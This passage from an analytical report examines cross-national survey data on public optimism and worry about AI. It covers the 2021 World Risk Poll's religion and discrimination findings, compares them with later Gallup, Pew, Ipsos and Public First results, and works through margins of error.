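On these assumptions, the gap falls from 16 points to about 10.

Results from a single country avoid this problem, and the Foundation published them for the United States. In that country, 25% of people who said religion was important expected AI to help, compared with 43% of those who said it was not. With about 1,000 interviews, this 18-point gap has a margin of error of about ±6 points before any design effect, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

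The Foundation suggests that religion may help to explain why Americans were less optimistic than Europeans, and its figures allow a test. In Northern and Western Europe, 31% of people said religion was important in their daily lives, compared with 58% in the United States. If the American share were also 31%, and each group's opinions stayed the same, the share of Americans expecting help would be:

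0.31 × 25 + 0.69 × 43 = 37%.

This is five points above the actual 32%, but well below the 48% in Northern and Western Europe. Religion could therefore account for about a third of the difference. Even non-religious Americans were less optimistic than Northern and Western Europeans as a whole.

The Foundation thinks the idea of AI makes many people uneasy "from a theological perspective", as genetically modified food and stem cell research do, but the poll did not include a question about religious teaching. An opinion of AI is unlikely to make someone religious. A more serious concern is that religious people may also differ from others in age, trust and attitude to science, which could explain their views of AI.

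Rice and Wu held several of these factors constant and still found that more religious people were less likely to call AI good. The least and most religious respondents differed by about 12 points. The link was significant in 11 of the 20 economies, but not in India or Japan. This partly fits a theological explanation, since some scholars they cite expect Hindu and Buddhist beliefs to raise fewer objections to AI than Christian ones. Holding views of science constant may also hide part of religion's influence, if religion affects views of science and these in turn affect views of AI.

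A newer analysis fits the explanation less well. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) used World Values Survey data from 24 countries, where interviews mostly began in 2024. It grouped the countries by their values, without using opinions of AI. In the most religious and traditional group (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco), 66% of people who gave a verdict said AI was good for humanity, compared with 61% in the most secular group, which includes Sweden, Japan and the United States.

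The comparison favours the religious group somewhat, because more people there had not heard of AI and so gave no opinion. But if religious belief generally made people uneasy about AI, these four countries should be among the least favourable towards it. Flanders and Nungsari found that the strongest predictor overall was whether people thought science and technology made the world better. That attitude is a plausible omitted factor in the World Risk Poll's results too.

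### Discrimination

Discrimination is the only past harm that the Foundation considers in its chapter on AI. The 2021 wave also covered harm at work, violence and severe weather, but in that chapter the Foundation does not compare answers about AI between people who had suffered these and people who had not.

The Foundation defines discrimination inconsistently. In the report's summary, the finding about individual countries covers discrimination based on skin colour, race or nationality, and religion, but the chapter lists sex instead of religion. The chapter is almost certainly right, because the survey question printed under its charts lists skin colour, ethnic group and gender. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People who have experienced discrimination have stronger views on AI* gives the same definition as the chapter.

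Worldwide, people who had experienced discrimination were more likely than others to say either that AI would help or that it would harm, but the split between the two answers was almost the same in both groups. But in 16 countries, people who had experienced discrimination were at least 10 percentage points more likely than others to expect harm. Three of these countries were among the most optimistic about AI in the world.

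| Country | Expecting harm: experienced discrimination (%) | Expecting harm: no such experience (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 26 | 14 | 12 |
| Denmark | 26 | 15 | 11 |
| Sweden | 21 | 11 | 10 |

The other 13 were Afghanistan, Ecuador, Israel, Mauritius, Mexico, Morocco, Nicaragua, Peru, Slovakia, South Africa, Switzerland, Turkey and Vietnam. The list may be incomplete, since it omits Armenia and Uzbekistan. A map in the Foundation's article shows both among the five countries with the widest gaps, at 14 to 17 points.

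Gaps like these are uncertain when one of the groups is small. Take a hypothetical country where Gallup interviews 1,000 people. Of the 150 who have experienced discrimination, 26% expect harm, compared with 14% of the other 850. The margin of error on the 12-point gap is:

1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74 / 150 + 0.14 × 0.86 / 850) = 0.074, or about ±7 points.

The true gap could therefore be anywhere from 5 to 19 points. The group that had experienced discrimination was probably larger in Norway. Overall, 18% of people there expected harm, which implies that about a third of Norwegians had experienced discrimination. This reduces the margin of error to about ±5 points. The Norwegian gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

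The count of 16 is less reliable, because the Foundation compared the groups in 118 countries and picked out the widest gaps. If the true gap were three points in every country, as it was worldwide, chance alone would push it to 10 points or more in about 5 countries with simple random samples, and in about 12 with a design effect of 1.9. These estimates assume that each country had groups of 150 and 850 people, with about 30% expecting harm. Some of the 16 countries are therefore probably on the list by chance. The Foundation did not say how many countries had a gap in the opposite direction, which would have helped to show how large a part chance played.

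Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Scandinavians optimistic about artificial intelligence* attributes the Nordic gaps to fears of bias. For example, software for analysing faces may work less well on some skin tones if developers train it on data that leaves out part of the population. The article also says that 65% of people in Scandinavia expected AI to help, which does not match the national figures of 54% to 58%. In Norway and Denmark, 26% of people who had experienced discrimination expected AI to cause harm, slightly below the worldwide 28%.

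The Foundation adds that David Hansson, a Danish software developer, may have made people in the region more aware of biased algorithms when he complained publicly in 2019 that his Apple credit card had 20 times his wife's limit. Regulators later cleared the companies involved. The example fits the data poorly because it concerned alleged sex discrimination, while the gaps in all three countries came more from people who had faced discrimination over race, nationality or skin colour.

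If awareness of biased algorithms were the main cause, the gaps should be widest where organisations use AI most. Norway, Denmark and Sweden fit that pattern, but Afghanistan and Nicaragua do not, and South Korea, Japan and Finland are not among the countries with the widest gaps. The poll did not include a question on whether people had heard of biased algorithms.

General distrust could explain the results equally well. Someone whom employers or officials have treated unfairly may expect any powerful new tool to do harm, without knowing how it works. The Foundation's figures on data theft are consistent with this. Among internet users, 54% of those who had experienced two or more forms of discrimination were very worried about theft of their personal information, compared with 42% of those who had experienced none. A wary person may also be more likely both to describe an experience as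 discrimination and to expect harm from AI. Comparing people with similar levels of trust in their government and courts would help separate general distrust from a specific fear of biased algorithms.

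## What later surveys and question tests show

South Koreans were among the least worried about AI in both 2021 and 2025, but much of the rest of the pattern looks different in newer surveys. Worry is now common in parts of Western Europe, where people viewed AI favourably in 2021, and Nigeria and India rank among the most optimistic countries in some polls. None of these surveys repeated the World Risk Poll's AI question, so some of the difference may come from how pollsters chose people and worded their questions.

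### Gallup's test interviews

In November and December 2025, Gallup tested draft questions about AI in cognitive interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Interviewers using this method ask people how they understood a question and how they arrived at their answer. Lau and Nugroho describe three findings relevant to the AI question.

First, an abstract definition confused people more than it helped them. The draft definition said AI lets computers do "things that usually require human thinking". Gallup replaced it with common uses, such as writing text or creating images, and the names of tools that people in each country would know. The 2021 definition, about machines or robots that can think, was just as abstract. The word "robots" gave people something to picture, but it may have given them the wrong idea of AI.

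Second, most participants took AI to mean chatbots. They often left out search tools, smart home devices and business forecasting systems, and some South Africans used "ChatGPT" as a name for AI in general. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so even if Gallup repeated the old question word for word today, many people would be judging a different technology.

Third, many participants resisted choosing between "more hopeful" and "more worried". One participant in India said they were 70% hopeful and 30% worried. Others wanted to separate the effects on themselves from the effects on other people, or AI today from AI in the future. Gallup's final questionnaire has a separate yes-or-no question for each feeling, so people can report being both happy and worried.

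The AI question avoided some of these problems. It specified people in the respondent's country and a period of 20 years, and the word "mostly" made the answer obvious for someone who was 70% hopeful. But it had no option for people who expected equal help and harm. Some of them may have reluctantly picked a side, and others may be among the 30% who gave no view. That 30% could therefore include people who had thought hard about AI as well as people who had never heard of it.

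The interviews also suggest that people who have never used AI can have considered opinions about it. One non-user in India explained that AI tools improve as they receive more training data. So people without internet access may have given considered answers in 2021 rather than guesses, although Gallup is still checking how well non-users understand the new questions.

The tests averaged 12 people per country, so they can reveal a problem but not how common it is. Even a random sample of 48 people would have a margin of error of ±14 points for a result of 50%. Gallup tested its new questions, not the 2021 one, and none of the four countries is in Eastern Asia or Eastern Africa, the regions with the most extreme answers in 2021.

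### Gallup's first results from 2026

Gallup published results for 37 countries in September 2026. In *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, Diego-Rosell (2026) concludes that optimism about AI outweighs concern across these countries, but that worry is high in the West.

These are early results from the 2026 World Poll, which Gallup is running with Microsoft. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, says the joint study will eventually cover 140 countries. Semafor's *Why your employees aren’t using AI* calls it the World Poll's AI module.

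Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, gives three headline results:

- in 34 of the 37 countries, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones;
- in 25, most adults who were aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives;
- in 18, most expected it to have a good effect on their country.

The last result is the closest to the AI question and the least favourable of the three. People seem more likely to expect benefits for themselves than for their country, just as the test participant in the United Kingdom worried more about other people's jobs than about personal risks.

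Gallup asked only people who had heard of AI about their attitudes toward it. In the median country, they made up 81% of adults. At that level, about 62% of them would have to hold a view for it to be the majority view among all adults (50 / 0.81). Some of the majorities would therefore disappear if Gallup counted everyone, as it did in 2021.

Reports differ on how many people use AI. According to Gault, the median share using it daily was 43%. But ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026), a news agency report in a Paraguayan newspaper, says that 57% on average had never used it. The two figures add up to 100%, so 43% is probably the share who had ever used AI.

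Negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Diego-Rosell told Gault that people in Egypt and Palestine may be reacting partly to the stress they already live with, though the data cannot show how much. The American and Egyptian results are not very surprising, since in 2021 Americans were evenly split and more Northern Africans expected harm than help.

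Worry was also high in the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West", and Diego-Rosell said it appeared to be uniquely Western. That seems premature, because results from about 100 countries were still to come and he had not yet seen those for France or Germany. Positive feelings still outweighed negative ones in all six countries, so high worry does not mean that people reject AI.

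### Three other surveys

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports on a survey of 25 countries in the first half of 2025. People could say that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Across the countries, a median of 34% were mainly concerned, 16% were mainly excited and 42% were equally both. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with 16% in South Korea.

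The polling company Ipsos has tracked opinion on AI every year since 2022. Its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that across 32 countries, about as many people say AI makes them excited as say it makes them nervous, and many feel both. People in Asia and Latin America are more likely to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to feel nervous.

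Public First, a British research firm, polled people in 15 countries on whether AI would make society better or worse. Nigerians were the most positive on balance, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil (GZERO Media, 2026). Americans and Canadians were the most negative, followed by people in France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Japan and Singapore were also surveyed but were not among the five most negative countries, so rich countries were not all equally negative.

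| Survey | Coverage | Survey mode | Subject of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2026 | 37 countries so far | Mostly face to face or telephone | Separate feelings about AI; its effect on daily life and on the country |
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | 25 countries, about 33,000 adults | Telephone in 13, face to face in 10, recruited panels in Australia and the United States | Concern, excitement or both equally about AI in daily life |
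| Ipsos, 2026 | 32 countries | Online | Benefits and drawbacks; excitement; nervousness |
| Public First, 2026 | 15 countries, over 18,000 people | Probably online | Whether AI will make society better or worse |

Pew has since polled 37 countries. Lippert and three colleagues (2026) report in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* that concern about AI is especially widespread in high-income countries and has grown in some places. Southern (2026) writes in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* that people in high-income countries are more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect AI to reduce jobs. This gives some reason to doubt Lloyd's Register Foundation's suggestion that fear of automation made people in less educated countries more negative in 2021.

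### How the later results compare with 2021

| Country or region | Help and harm in 2021 (%) | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 70 and 15 | 16% mainly concerned (Pew Research Center) |
| Germany | 59 and 20 | Among the five most negative of 15 countries (Public First) |
| United States | 32 and 34 | About half mainly concerned (Pew Research Center); more negative feelings than positive (Gallup) |
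| Latin America and the Caribbean | 30 and 34 | More positive than Europe (Ipsos); about half of Brazilians mainly concerned (Pew Research Center) |
| Southern Asia | 31 and 36 | India third most positive of 15 countries (Public First) |
| Central/Western Africa | 30 and 37 | Nigeria most positive of 15 countries (Public First) |

The biggest changes are in Europe and in some poorer countries. In 2021, richer regions tended to view AI more favourably, though with large exceptions. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* now finds that richer countries are consistently more pessimistic. It places South Korea, India, Israel and Nigeria at the optimistic end, and notes that they have little in common in income, geography or politics.

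Differences between groups of people have changed much less. Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* finds that older people, women, people with less education and those who go online less often are particularly likely to be more concerned than excited. Ipsos (2026) likewise finds that men are generally more positive than women, and that people with higher incomes are the most positive and least nervous.

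So better-off people tend to be more optimistic about AI, even though better-off countries tend to be less optimistic. As with internet use in 2021, a pattern between countries may not hold among people within them.

### Possible reasons for the differences

**Online samples** leave out people who are offline, and these were less favourable to AI in 2021. In Central/Western Africa, only 27% of people had recently used the internet. Suppose that internet users there differed from other people as much as they did worldwide, with 16 points more expecting help and 6 points fewer expecting harm. A survey of internet users alone would then have found:

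- help: 30 + 0.73 × 16 = 42%;
- harm: 37 − 0.73 × 6 = 33%.

The region's net score would have risen from −7 to +9, a large effect, but still well below Northern and Western Europe's +21. In Latin America, where 80% of people were online, the same calculation gives an even split, 33% to 33%. The true effect could be smaller, because the worldwide gap partly reflects where internet users live, or larger, because people who join online panels are often more educated and urban than other internet users.

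Survey results may depend heavily on method. Brazil, for example, was among the most positive countries in Public First's survey but among the most concerned in Pew Research Center's, which interviewed Brazilians face to face. The surveys also differed in their questions and dates, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the sample.

Surveys also disagree about who knows most about AI. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports higher self-rated AI training and literacy in emerging economies than in advanced ones. Yet Pew Research Center found that only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI, compared with around half of Germans and Japanese. Both findings could be right if the people who answered the Melbourne survey in emerging economies were unusually well connected to the internet.

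Still, the optimism in Nigeria and India is probably not just a product of online polling. The note to the Economics Observatory chart uses the wording of Pew's question, which suggests that its list of optimistic countries draws on Pew's data. Pew interviewed people in both countries face to face.

**Leaving out people who have not heard of AI** raises the percentages for both help and harm. If Gallup had left out 19% of people in 2021, and none of them had given a view, the worldwide result would have been 48% for help and 35% for harm instead of 39% and 28%. This can turn a minority into a majority. Where more people answer harm than help, it can reverse the order only if many of those left out had answered "mostly harm", perhaps because they disliked the idea of a robot that thinks. The 2021 figures do not separate people who had heard of AI from people who had not, so they do not show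 how many of the second group answered "mostly harm".

Question wording has a large effect on how favourable the world appears towards AI. In Pew Research Center's medians, people who were mainly concerned outnumbered those who were mainly excited by about two to one, but positive feelings were more common than negative ones in nearly all of Gallup's 37 countries. The surveys covered different countries, but that is unlikely to explain such a contrast. Someone can expect AI to be useful without being excited about it. Wording probably affects the order of countries less than the overall level, although words like "excited" and "worried" may be stronger in some languages than in others.

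**A real change of opinion** is the most likely explanation for Germany's fall from the ten most positive of 121 countries to the five most negative of 15, though Public First's smaller set of countries exaggerates the fall. About nine in ten people in Northern and Western Europe were already online in 2021, so an online sample there misses few people. Public First's question about making society better or worse is also fairly close to the choice between help and harm. Wording alone would need to have a very large effect to change Germany's position this much.

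The timing also fits. Ipsos recorded a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared, and little change on average since then. Both surveys belong to the same series, so a change of pollster or method cannot explain the shift. Opinion has changed more in some countries. *Public Opinion*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that concern about AI in India rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, while excitement rose by only 2. Even if Indians are more optimistic than they were in 2021, their views have not improved steadily.

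Western worry also appears in telephone and panel surveys by Gallup and Pew Research Center, so online sampling cannot be the main reason for it. It is not yet clear how much of the optimism in poorer countries reflects a real change in views and how much comes from question wording or sampling. Gallup's remaining 2026 results should help because they use the same kind of sample as the World Risk Poll, which would leave the new wording and the exclusion of people unaware of AI as the main differences in method.

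### Awareness, knowledge and trust

The most detailed statistical evidence on what shapes these opinions also predates ChatGPT. Rice and Wu analysed a Pew survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies that ended in March 2020, so their study helps explain the World Risk Poll's results more than those from 2026.

They started from the theory of diffusion of innovations, which holds that people are uncertain about anything new and become less so through awareness, knowledge and trust. They measured trust by how far people relied on the government, the military, the news media, scientists and business leaders to do what was right. They measured awareness by how often people came across science news, and also considered how well people thought the media covered science. None of these measures shows what people knew about AI, so the evidence on knowledge is indirect.

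Every factor in the study had a small link to opinion of AI. Together, the factors explained 14% of the variation in one analysis and 19% in another. The links with trust and science news were fairly consistent across economies.

Differences between economies explained only 5% to 7% of the variation. This sounds negligible, but the share calling AI good for society still ranged from 43% to 85%, with an average of 65%, among people who gave a verdict. For a yes-or-no answer with that average, the total variance is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The typical distance of an economy from the average is then roughly:

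- at 5%: √(0.05 × 0.2275) = 0.107, or 11 points;
- at 7%: √(0.07 × 0.2275) = 0.126, or 13 points.

National gaps can thus be wide even though people in the same country disagree far more with each other than countries do.

Trust may also help explain the later pattern. Pew Research Center found that people who were more enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. In India, 89% of people trusted their country to do this, compared with 22% in Greece, where about half were mainly concerned about AI. Ipsos describes the United States as an outlier with low trust and high nervousness. But people who like AI may also judge its regulators more favorably, so trust could be a result of optimism as well as a cause.

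The same problem affects the link between use and opinion. Gallup found in 2026 that frequent users trusted AI more and worried less, which fits the Foundation's idea that familiarity makes people comfortable. But Diego-Rosell told Gault that it was unclear whether experience builds trust or whether people who already trust AI are more willing to use it. Gallup's measure of trust also covers only whether AI gives accurate information, and a person can trust a chatbot's answers while still expecting AI to put other people out of work.
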